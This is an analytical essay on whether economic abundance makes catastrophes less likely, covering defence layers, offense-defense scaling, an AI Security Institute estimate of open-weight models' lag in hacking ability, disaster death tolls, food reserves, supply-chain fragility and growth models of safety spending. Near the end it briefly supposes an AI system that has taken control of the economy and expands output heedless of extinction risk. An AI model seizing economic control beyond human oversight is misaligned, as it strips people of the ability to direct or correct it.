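Another reassuring argument does depend on wealth itself. If the world were rich enough, a ruler who owned everything would need only a little goodwill to make everyone comfortable. Paying 8 billion people 20,000 dollars a year each would cost 160 trillion dollars, more than the world now produces. If output grew tenfold, it would cost about 14 per cent of the total, and if output grew a thousandfold, about 0.14 per cent.

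Oil monarchies offer some support for this. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in early 2011, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia promised about 130 billion dollars of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. But he was sharing money to avoid sharing power, and he had reason to fear his people. If automated forces removed that fear, rulers would have only goodwill as a reason to share. Goodwill might be enough for them to provide food and medicine, which would cost them almost nothing, but it is less likely to make them share political power, a positional good that they can't give away and keep.

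The cost of generosity might also fall less than calculated, because the fixed payment of 20,000 dollars is enough only if prices stay roughly as they are. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI-run businesses could compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. Food could then become unaffordable while entertainment became almost free.

A government that lives on taxes needs productive citizens. Even reliable government payments would make the people who live on them dependent on the government, which could threaten to cut them off. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that redistribution may relieve poverty while making people more dependent on the state's good behaviour. Amodei mentions universal capital accounts as well as a tax-funded basic income. These accounts would give each person their own investments, so their income wouldn't depend on a yearly government decision. People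 would still need courts and police to enforce their ownership, and a ruler who no longer needed anyone's cooperation could ignore the courts and command the police.

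## Defence, reserves and dependence

Even a government that answers to its people can't stop every attack or accident. Once one begins, the number of deaths depends on how quickly people contain it and what the survivors have to live on. Abundance could help with both, because a rich society can afford vaccine factories, spare power lines and full granaries. But attackers can use cheap technology too, and companies often make goods cheaper by getting rid of their reserves.

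### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers that protect humanity. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. An event has to get through all three to cause extinction, so its probability of doing so is

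*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*,

where *c* is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction.

If *c* is 20 per cent, *g* is 10 per cent and *e* is 5 per cent, the chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent. Halving any one of the three halves that chance, and halving all of them cuts it to an eighth. Reducing each by a tenth of its value lowers the chance by 27 per cent. The effect of a cut depends on its size relative to the original value, so cutting *e* from 5 to 3 per cent reduces the risk of extinction by 40 per cent, while cutting *c* by the same two points, from 20 to 18 per cent, reduces it by only 10 per cent. However, cutting *e* does not make global catastrophes rarer, because their probability is *c* × *g*.

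Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise governments to work out which of the three probabilities they could halve the most times with a given budget. For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 100 per cent and little could be done to lower it after the impact, so they would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. Against most threats, the cheap improvements to any one layer soon run out, and the next pound does more good in another. They conclude that a society should invest in all three layers if its total budget is large enough. Rich countries can afford this, but a poor country may have to choose one layer.

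The layers can also interfere with one another. Travel restrictions that slow a pandemic might also slow research on a cure. And one disaster can weaken the defences against the next. In 1977 a bomb at an airport in the Canary Islands forced airliners to divert to nearby Tenerife. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway there, so departing planes had to taxi along the runway, where two jumbo jets collided, killing 583 people.

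Responding to a catastrophe works best when the damage spreads in stages. Missiles can destroy a country within an hour, but an epidemic has to spread from person to person. If infections double every three days, a government that acts 15 days sooner faces 1/32 as many infections. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend early detection and ready-made plans, and they advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer.

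### When both sides can afford more

Abundance gives both attackers and defenders more resources. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine who gains if both sides increase their efforts. One of their examples is the search for "zero days", software flaws that an attacker has found but the defender hasn't.

In their model, a program might contain 10 flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them on average. The attacker and the defender search independently, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. If the attacker makes *A* units of effort and the defender *D*, neither more than 10, the expected number of flaws that the attacker can use is

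*A* × (10 − *D*)/10.

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use nearly everything it discovers. When both search hard, the defender has already repaired most of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. In the table, the attacker does as well when each side finds nine flaws as when each finds one, so a defender may have to spend a great deal before it is any safer than at the start.

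Invasions follow the same pattern. If a defender has too few troops to guard its whole border, an invader can mass its own at a gap. With enough troops, the defender can close the gaps and fight from behind cover everywhere, which gives it the advantage. France's Maginot Line didn't extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the Germans went round it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the French would have done better if both countries had been able to spend twice as much.

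The software result assumes that the number of flaws stays the same, but AI makes it easier to write new programs, which bring new flaws. If both sides double their effort from 5 to 10 while the number of flaws doubles from 10 to 20, the attacker can expect to have 5 usable flaws. If the number had stayed at 10, the attacker would have none. But if both sides rely on similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

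Missile defence may never reach the stage at which more spending favours the defender. Suppose the defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. If the attacker fires 10 missiles, about 2 get through, and if it fires 1,000, about 200 do. A defender could in theory fill the sky with interceptors, but they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe were considering attacks on a warship. In a nuclear attack on a city, even two missiles getting through would be a disaster, so the world would be more dangerous if missiles and interceptors were both plentiful.

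Making attack easier doesn't always leave states worse off, according to *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they have to pay for large armies and any war is a big one. If attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and cheaper. This last result may hold for conquest with tanks, but it is a poor guide to nuclear or biological weapons, because an attack with them could be easy and still kill millions.

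### Making protective technology first

If some technologies help the defender and others the attacker, the order in which they arrive matters. In 2002 Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", or delaying technologies that increase existential risk and speeding up those that reduce it. For example, a government might fund better masks and vaccines now and put off funding tools that make viruses easier to design. The dangerous tools would probably still arrive, but people would have some protection by then.

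Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a similar proposal in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, and the "d" also stands for decentralization. He wants people to develop protective technologies faster, without putting any one government or company in charge. His examples include air filters, ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs, and more secure software. He is wary of universal surveillance like Bostrom's panopticon, because everyone would depend on whoever ran it.

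The main objection to both proposals is that many tools serve attack as well as defence. A program that finds flaws for a company to repair can also find them for a thief. A missile shield could make its owner more willing to strike first, because the shield would have to stop only the few missiles that survived the strike. An army that had vaccinated its own soldiers could release a germ with less fear of harming them. Sometimes nobody foresees the harmful use. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile for pest control reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated mice.

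This is a strong objection to sorting whole fields of research into safe and dangerous ones, but a weaker objection to sorting particular products. An air filter is almost useless as a weapon, and it works whether a germ came from nature, an accident or an enemy. Granaries and smoke alarms are similar. When a tool is useful for both attack and defence, defenders can still gain by having it first. If the defender in the software example finds eight of the ten flaws before the attacker starts looking, the attacker can never have more than two.

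### How long defenders have

Defenders can prepare between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. For nuclear weapons this period has lasted more than eighty years so far, but for hacking with AI it may last only months. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the delay for AI hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The paper compared closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run.

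AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and concluded that they performed about as well as the best closed models of 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matched closed models from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from November 2025.

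AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight than the short tasks because it had fewer of them. The results also don't show whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. The estimate covers only hacking, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the gap in general ability at four to eight months.

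Even with a short delay, the difference in ability can be large if the leading models have just improved suddenly. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen, and its estimate can't show how soon open-weight models will catch up with them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later British and American test, another open-weight model, Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models.

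Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't take them back or stop people from removing the safeguards. Such a model may also be very cheap to run. AISI calculates that one long run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although that model didn't get as far.

Time to prepare for a threat helps only if people use it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry worm used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals that hadn't installed the patch had to cancel thousands of appointments. Biological defences take longer to develop. The first Covid-19 vaccines to complete large trials were approved about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which people regarded as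 astonishingly fast. If dangerous biological capabilities spread as quickly as AISI says hacking skills do, a vaccine would come too late unless work on it had already begun.

### Wealth and disaster deaths

The best evidence that wealth makes disasters less deadly comes from earthquakes, floods and storms, which strike rich and poor countries alike. *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) compared 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Richer countries had as many natural disasters as poorer ones, but fewer deaths from them. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

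Newer figures show the same pattern. *Poverty & Death*, from the United Nations' disaster-reduction office, counts 1.35 million deaths from natural hazards between 1996 and 2015. The poorest countries lost the most people per disaster and relative to their population. In an older index, described in UN News' *Millions of natural disaster deaths could be averted by better preparedness*, poor countries had 11 per cent of the people exposed to natural hazards but more than 53 per cent of the deaths, so an exposed person was about nine times as likely to die there as elsewhere. Giuseppe Formetta and Luc Feyen reported in 2019 that the death rate among people exposed to weather-related disasters had fallen more than sixfold worldwide since the 1980s, and that the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed.

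In early 2010, an earthquake in Chile released about 500 times as much energy as one in Haiti. It killed about 500 people, while estimates of the death toll in Haiti range from 100,000 to more than 300,000. Chile was much richer and had enforced strict building rules for decades. But wealth can't explain the whole difference, because the Haitian earthquake was shallow and struck right beside the capital.

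A country doesn't have to be rich to save most of these lives. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh in 1970. Cyclone Sidr, a storm of similar strength, killed about 3,400 in 2007, when Bangladesh was still poor. By then it had radio warnings, tens of thousands of trained volunteers and concrete shelters on the coast, none of which cost much. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to wealth may therefore come from good organisation, which rich countries tend to have but poorer ones can build.

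### Food after a global catastrophe

After a nuclear war, hunger could kill more people than the bombs. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that smoke from a war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. Other researchers think burning cities would send up much less smoke. A very large volcanic eruption could also ruin harvests around the world.

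The world's grain stocks equal about 30 per cent of a year's use. If harvests fell by 90 per cent and grain use did not change, the stocks would last about four months. But more than a third of the calories in the world's crops go to animals, and some of the rest becomes fuel. If ending these uses halved the demand for grain, the stocks would last about nine months. A rich world that eats a lot of meat therefore has an extra reserve, but only if governments act before farmers feed the grain to their animals.

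The world would need about four times its present grain stocks to get through three years of such harvests, even at the lower rate of use. Buying that much grain quickly would raise food prices for people who can barely afford food now. In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce therefore proposed replacing stockpiles with foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on dead trees, bacteria fed on natural gas, and sugar that converted paper mills could make from wood.

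Seaweed grows quickly even in dim light. Florian Jehn and colleagues estimated in 2024 that, 9 to 14 months after a nuclear war, new seaweed farms could produce the equivalent of 45 per cent of humanity's food needs, including seaweed used for animal feed and fuel. The stretched grain stocks would run out after about nine months, leaving little time to spare. Nobody has produced any of these foods on such a scale in an emergency, and doing so would require working factories, ships and power stations. An abundant economy would have more of these to convert, but it would also suffer more if they had stopped working.

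### The fragile world hypothesis

Reserves cost money, so a company that holds fewer can usually charge less. *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (Manheim, 2020) argues that cutting reserves for this reason could eventually destroy civilization, even if nobody invents a terrible weapon. Its hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. The paper is about whole economies, whereas Perrow's system accidents happen inside a single plant.

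The supply of a product that needs many inputs is less reliable than the supply of any one input. If a factory needs 50 different parts, and the supply of each has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is 22 per cent. If every part has a second, independent supplier that is just as reliable, the chance that the factory has to stop falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if the second supplier buys its materials from the same place as the first, it offers much less protection.

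Carmakers had tried to protect themselves against shortages by using several suppliers of metallic paint. But all of these suppliers bought pigment from a single factory, as the carmakers discovered when the 2011 Japanese tsunami shut it down. Manheim cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing that found 12 to 13 per cent of companies' direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers as one another.

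The world would have trouble managing without computer chips. According to an American industry study in 2021, 92 per cent of the capacity for making the most advanced chips was in Taiwan, which has frequent earthquakes and which China claims as its own. A war there could cut off most of that supply just when other countries needed it to replace lost equipment.

Farming shows how dependence builds up. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and a farmer who lost a horse could often borrow one from a neighbour. Modern farms may rely on satellites, microchips and software that runs on distant computers. If that software fails, the neighbours lose it at the same time. Farms cannot easily go back to the old methods once the workers who knew them have retired and the equipment has been scrapped.

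Companies have too little reason to prevent such failures. Suppose a supplier's breakdown would cost its owners 10 million dollars, the company's entire value, and its customers another 90 million. Backup equipment that removed a 5 per cent yearly chance of a breakdown would be worth 500,000 dollars a year to the owners but 5 million to owners and customers together. If it cost 1 million a year, the owners wouldn't buy it. Manheim adds that moderate spending on safety could eventually make matters worse, because if failures become rare but still possible, people will keep connecting more systems, and an eventual failure will bring down more of them.

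Manheim lists assumptions that his hypothesis depends on. One is that critical technologies will keep favouring efficiency over robustness. Computer networks are an exception, because engineers designed them to keep working when parts fail. Another is that people won't have far more resources than they can use. He cites Drexler's vision of the future as a case in which people could easily spare the resources for robustness. So the effect of abundance depends partly on whether people use it to lower prices or to build spare capacity, and fierce competition would push them towards lower prices.

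The argument that particular supply chains are fragile is convincing, but the argument that this fragility makes the collapse of civilization nearly certain is much weaker. In 2020 Covid-19 closed factories and borders worldwide, and many goods ran short for a year or more. Yet the power stayed on in most places, and the world's farmers harvested a record cereal crop. This was a real test of a very interconnected economy, though a fairly mild one, since nearly all workers survived. Engineers can also find and correct fragility, and Manheim recommends that governments look for it and invest more in technologies that promote resilience.

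### When nobody outside can help

Every disaster in Kahn's study left most of the world untouched, so the affected country could bring in foreign rescuers, borrow money and buy food abroad. If 100 countries of equal size each grew just enough food for themselves and one lost half its harvest, the others could make up the loss by sending it about 0.5 per cent of theirs. If all of them lost half, none would have food to spare.

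Countries may stop helping one another well before that point. The World Trade Organization reported that by late April 2020, 80 countries and territories had restricted exports because of the pandemic, mostly exports of masks, medicines and other medical supplies. In early 2008, after several governments had limited rice exports, the world price of rice more than doubled in about four months, although the harvest had been good.

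Some of the advantages of wealth should still work in a global catastrophe. Strong buildings stay standing without foreign help, and a hospital can use the medicine in its storeroom. Others, such as credit and imports, would disappear, and nobody has measured how much of the lower death toll in rich countries depends on them. Wealth might also become a disadvantage. An essay in Edge's *What Should We Be Worried About?* (2013) points out that worldwide food distribution prevents famine almost everywhere, but makes mass starvation more likely if it breaks down. A city whose food arrives by lorry every day could run out sooner than a village with its own fields, unless the disaster had killed the crops. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues likewise suggest that growing specialisation and interdependence may weaken resilience, the last layer of defence.

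Covid-19 struck nearly every country at once, and a country's wealth was a poor predictor of how well it coped. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic, but both had higher death rates than many countries ranked below them. This is partly because rich countries have more old people, whom the virus was much more likely to kill, but Japan has an even older population and had a far lower death rate.

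Even the countries most likely to help others after a catastrophe might be unable to. New Zealand exports much more food than its people eat, and its distance from the probable targets might spare it the worst of a nuclear war. But it closed its only oil refinery in 2022 because importing fuel was cheaper, and its tractors, lorries and cargo ships still need that fuel.

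## Whether richer societies buy more safety

The safety a society gains from getting richer depends partly on how it divides the extra wealth between protection and everything else, including weapons and dangerous experiments. Some economists expect the share spent on protection to rise with income, and think this could eventually reduce the risk of catastrophe.

### Why safety may be a luxury

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that safety is what economists call a luxury, a good on which people spend a larger share of their income as they get richer. Once people have a good house and plenty to eat, another thousand dollars adds little to their lives, but they have more to lose by dying. In an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), Aschenbrenner writes that people value life more as they grow richer and so care more about preventing a catastrophe, which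 is known as the wealth effect.

The strength of the wealth effect depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called gamma (*γ*). A common formula for the value of living for a year at consumption *C* is

(*C*^(1 − *γ*) − 1)/(1 − *γ*).

*C* = 1 is the level of consumption at which life is barely worth living, so the formula gives it a value of zero, the same as death. When *γ* is 1, the formula becomes the natural logarithm of *C*, and every doubling of consumption adds the same value, as in Drexler's argument about rival states. When *γ* is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and the value of a year of life can never exceed 1/(*γ* − 1), however rich people get.

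Suppose *γ* is 1.5 and someone consumes 20,000 dollars a year, nine times the level at which life is only just worth living. By this formula, a further year of life is worth 80,000 dollars to them, or four years' consumption. If their consumption doubles to 40,000 dollars, a further year is worth about 260,000 dollars, more than three times as much as before.

### A planner who can give up consumption

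Trammell and Aschenbrenner build this idea into a model of the whole world. An imaginary planner decides each year how much of its potential output people may consume:

*C* = *A* × *x*.

*A* is the most that people could consume with the technology they have, and *x* is the fraction, between 0 and 1, that the planner lets them consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like disease monitoring or by doing without dangerous but productive methods. The hazard rate is

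*k* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*,

where *k* is a constant, *α* (alpha) measures how fast danger grows with technology, and *β* (beta) measures how strongly it responds to restraint.

Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 2. If technology doubles and *x* stays the same, the hazard doubles. If people instead keep their consumption at the old level and spend the whole gain on safety, *x* halves. That cuts the hazard to a quarter of what it would have been, which is half its old level. The hazard falls only because *β* is larger than *α*, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume. Otherwise, spending the whole gain on safety would not lower the hazard, and people could avoid a catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

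The planner maximises total value over all future years, giving less weight to later years and none to years after a catastrophe. Giving up 1 per cent of consumption reduces this year's value by *C*^(1 − *γ*)/100 units and lowers the hazard by about *β* per cent. If *v* is the value of the whole future, that lower hazard is worth *β* × hazard × *v*/100 units.

At first, consumption is low and precious, so the cost is greater than the benefit. The planner leaves *x* at 1, and the hazard rises along with technology. As people get richer, the cost falls (if *γ* is above 1), while the benefit grows because both the hazard and the value of the future are rising. Eventually the two are equal, and from then on the planner lowers *x* just fast enough to keep them equal:

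*β* × hazard × *v* = *C*^(1 − *γ*).

With *γ* at 1.5, a hundredfold rise in consumption shrinks the right-hand side to a tenth of its size. The value of the future can't shrink to match, and it can't grow forever because a year of life has a maximum value. So the hazard has to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested in 1955 that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops.

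If *γ* is below 1, the value of the future grows without limit, as fast as the right-hand side does, and the hazard settles at a constant level. If *γ* is exactly 1, the hazard falls towards zero, but too slowly for its sum over all years to be finite. Long-run survival is possible only if *γ* is above 1. The table uses the values of *α* and *β* above and assumes that growth and the planner's discount rate are both 2 per cent a year.

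| *γ* | What the hazard does in the long run | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Settles at about 0.3% a year | 0 |
| 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/time | 0 |
| 1.5 | Falls by 0.4% of its level each year | Above 0 |
| 2 | Falls by 0.67% of its level each year | Above 0 |

Even a planner who cares fairly little about the distant future eventually spends enough on safety, as long as *γ* is above 1 and technology keeps improving.

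### A slow decline

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the case in which *γ* is 1.5. They choose the remaining parameters so that the hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. The timing of the peak is therefore an assumption, not a forecast. The hazard peaks at about 0.18 per cent a year, and the chance of surviving for ever, starting from today, is about 65 per cent.

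Once the hazard starts to fall, it falls very slowly. Its eventual yearly rate of decline is

(*β* − *α*) × (*γ* − 1)/(*β* + *γ* − 1) × growth = 1 × 0.5/2.5 × 2% = 0.4%.

At that rate, the hazard takes more than 170 years to halve. It doesn't return to today's level for about 125 years, and more than nine-tenths of the cumulative risk comes after the peak. Risk therefore falls much more gradually than in the usual idea of a time of perils, in which it drops to a very low level once humanity survives a few dangerous centuries.

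Even this slow decline takes an enormous sacrifice. In the long run, potential consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, but the fraction that people consume shrinks by 1.2 per cent a year, so actual consumption grows by only 0.8 per cent. Two centuries after the peak, people consume about a twelfth of what they could. They still consume more than seven times as much as people do today, so they might not feel deprived. But no country has ever given up close to eleven-twelfths of its income for safety. At the height of the Second World War, Britain spent about half of its national income on the war, but only for a few years and against a visible enemy.

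The simulation also has no spending on existential safety until the hazard peaks, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit is unappealing. They show that if the first small precautions are extremely effective, the planner starts taking them while the hazard is still rising. Actual spending is above zero but tiny. They cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about 100 million dollars in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, which is less than two millionths of its consumption. They consider this a large underestimate of the true sacrifice, because it leaves out precautions that people take mainly against smaller disasters and the cost of obeying regulations.

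This is the December 2024 version. The abstract of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's December 2025 version keeps the Kuznets curve, but its main conclusion is now that the rate of technological progress that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high, rather than that faster progress usually lowers the risk. According to a passage from the new version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), there can be an upper limit if running experiments faster adds disproportionately to the danger.

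### Is gamma above 1?

Economists usually estimate *γ* from how people work, save and invest, and most of the estimates Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on are between 1 and 2. But these personal choices may be a poor guide to what a whole society would give up to avoid extinction. The value people put on their own lives is more relevant.

Economists infer this value from choices about small risks. If 10,000 workers each demand an extra 1,000 dollars a year to do a job that is expected to kill one of them each year, together they are asking 10 million dollars for one expected death, a figure called the value of a statistical life. Under the formula above, this value should rise by more than *γ* per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income, so it should grow faster than income if *γ* is above 1.

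The evidence is divided. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn estimated in 2004 that the value of a life in the United States rose by 1.5 to 1.7 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income per person between 1940 and 1980. That fits a *γ* somewhat above 1. But in a 2003 review, Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy estimated a rise of only 0.5 to 0.6 per cent. In 2017 Viscusi and Clayton Masterman found 0.5 to 0.7 per cent for the United States and slightly above 1 per cent for other countries. Taken literally, the lower American estimates imply a *γ* below 1, which makes long-run survival impossible in the model. Louis Kaplow pointed out in 2005 that estimates this low are hard to reconcile with how cautious people are about risking money.

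Costa and Kahn's approach is more relevant here because they followed one country as it grew richer. The lower estimates come largely from comparing groups of workers at about the same time, and a worker who earns more than his neighbours still lives under the same safety laws. But Costa and Kahn had data from only five census years, so their result can't settle the question alone.

Health spending offers some support for the idea that richer societies buy more safety. Americans spent about 5 per cent of their income on health in 1950 and about 15 per cent in 2000. In 2007, Robert Hall and Charles Jones attributed the rise to growing wealth and projected that the best share to spend on health would probably exceed 30 per cent by the middle of this century. But new treatments and generous insurance also raised spending, and the actual share has stayed near 17 or 18 per cent since 2010, except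 during the pandemic.

The death rate from workplace injuries in America also fell, by about 90 per cent between 1933 and 1997, partly because fewer people worked in mines and on farms. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says that models in which richer societies "pivot to safety" seem consistent with the data. That conclusion is reasonable for dangers such as these, which people can see and largely reduce for themselves.

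### Pollution that fell and pollution that didn't

Pollution is a better test of whether rich societies deal with shared dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard formula closely resembles one economist Nancy Stokey used for environmental damage in 1998. In her model, pollution rises while people are poor and falls once they are rich enough to value clean air more than extra goods.

Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger reported in 1995 that many kinds of air and water pollution rise as a poor country grows and then fall as it gets richer, a pattern economists call the environmental Kuznets curve. In most cases, pollution began to fall before income reached 8,000 dollars per person in 1985 prices. American emissions of sulphur dioxide, which damages lungs and causes acid rain, fell by more than 90 per cent between 1970 and 2020, while the economy almost quadrupled.

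A 1992 World Bank study by Nemat Shafik and Sushenjit Bandyopadhyay found, however, that household waste and carbon dioxide emissions per person kept rising with income. Carbon dioxide emissions have since fallen in many rich countries, but world emissions from fossil fuels in 2024 were about two and a half times those of 1970.

One likely reason for the difference is who benefits from cleaning up. A city that removes sulphur from its own air gets much of the benefit, whereas a country that cuts its carbon emissions shares the benefit with the whole world. Protection against existential risk is more like cutting carbon emissions. Countries can cooperate on a global problem, as they did to repair the ozone layer, but that problem had cheap solutions.

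Income may also matter less than these curves suggest. In a 2004 review, David Stern argued that the statistics behind them were weak, and that some poorer countries were adopting rich countries' pollution standards soon after the rich countries did. Later, China's sulphur dioxide emissions fell by about 75 per cent in ten years, according to satellite measurements published by Can Li and colleagues in 2017. China did this at a much lower income than the United States had when it began its own clean-up. Cheaper equipment and the example of other countries can make people safer before they are rich, although countries facing an entirely new danger have no example to copy.

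### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The wealth effect also means that rich people should be less willing to risk their survival to get richer. Charles Jones applied this to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In one of his examples, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction, and society can stop using it at any time. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10 per cent in every later year, but adds a 1 per cent chance of losing all those years. So people should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1 per cent chance of losing that year then cancels out the 10 per cent gain in consumption.

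Jones assumes that a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. If *γ* is 1, this ratio reaches ten after 40 years of rapid growth, when people are 55 times richer but have run a one in three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, people should stop the rapid growth after four and a half years, when they are only 57 per cent richer and have run a risk of about 4 per cent.

*AI acceleration*, from Faster, Please!, explains that Jones makes an exception for longer lives. An extra decade of good health needn't be worth less than the one before, whereas a second house is worth less than the first. If people have a 1 per cent chance of dying each year and discount the future at another 1 per cent, their remaining life is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. If AI halved the death rate, it would be worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years, and people who cared only about themselves would accept up to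 a 25 per cent chance of extinction to get it. This result doesn't depend on *γ*, but the calculation gives no weight to future generations.

In a 2025 paper, Jones found that under most of the assumptions he tried, it was worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the danger from AI. If a life is worth 10 million dollars, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. He also noted that Americans in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a risk of death of roughly 0.3 per cent. The pandemic is good evidence that a rich society will pay a great deal for safety once people are dying, but weaker evidence that it will pay in advance.

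In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider a benevolent planner who chooses between safe growth of 1.75 per cent a year without transformative AI and growth of 30 per cent a year with it, but with some chance of immediate extinction. The middle column of the table gives the highest chance of extinction the planner would accept at a discount rate of 3 per cent.

| *γ* | Growiec and Prettner's result | If a year of life is worth four times a year's consumption |
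|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 21% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 11% |

The tiny figures in the middle column depend not only on *γ* but also on an implicit assumption that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life is only just worth living. With *γ* at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth more than 400 times a year's consumption, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses four and Jones uses six. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with a year of life worth four times a year's consumption. The planner is again more cautious when *γ* is higher, but it would accept a risk of extinction that most people would find appalling, partly because it gives little weight to the distant future.

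Growiec and Prettner are right that the case for caution doesn't require a high probability of disaster. But their precise thresholds reflect how they measure consumption more than how much risk a society should run. The two columns also show the wealth effect. With *γ* above 1, people far above bare subsistence have much less to gain from further growth, so they should risk less to get it.

In another scenario, an AI system that has taken control of the economy keeps expanding output without detecting that this raises the risk of extinction. People become steadily richer, but nobody spends anything on safety, and extinction eventually becomes certain. Growth reduces this risk only if whoever controls the economy wants safety and can recognise the danger.

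### Governments are not the planner

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that there is little support for the hypothesis that we are living through a time of perils. He criticizes, among other things, an earlier version of the growth model, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2020. In that version, the hazard depended on how much people consumed and how many safety goods they produced. Thorstad objects that the gravest dangers come from technologies such as engineered germs and advanced AI, not from consumption, so a society could consume modestly and still invent a deadly virus.

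Trammell and Aschenbrenner's newer model makes the hazard depend directly on technology, which they believe answers this objection. It answers only part of it, because the model still assumes that giving up enough consumption can make any technology safe. That is plausible for reactors and laboratories, which owners can rebuild or close, but much less so for a weapon like Bostrom's easy nukes, which anyone who knows the method could make at home. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, another critique of the 2020 version, calls its conclusions "not very robust", mainly because a simple equation represents everything that might cause a catastrophe. The 2020 version itself acknowledged that catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

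In an online discussion of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), a reader quotes a more basic objection from Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk. Shulman says that treating safety policy as one collective decision by humanity is "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A single planner for the whole world would never have built a nuclear arsenal, because it would have had nobody to fight. It would also have prepared for a coronavirus pandemic after SARS, and would spend far more on clean energy research.

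Shulman thinks governments take many of the worst risks because they fear their rivals, and that this fear doesn't go away when they get richer. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2024, thousands of times more than any plausible estimate of spending on existential safety. Nuclear arsenals have shrunk by more than four-fifths since 1986, which the end of the Cold War and arms control treaties explain better than the world's large rise in income does.

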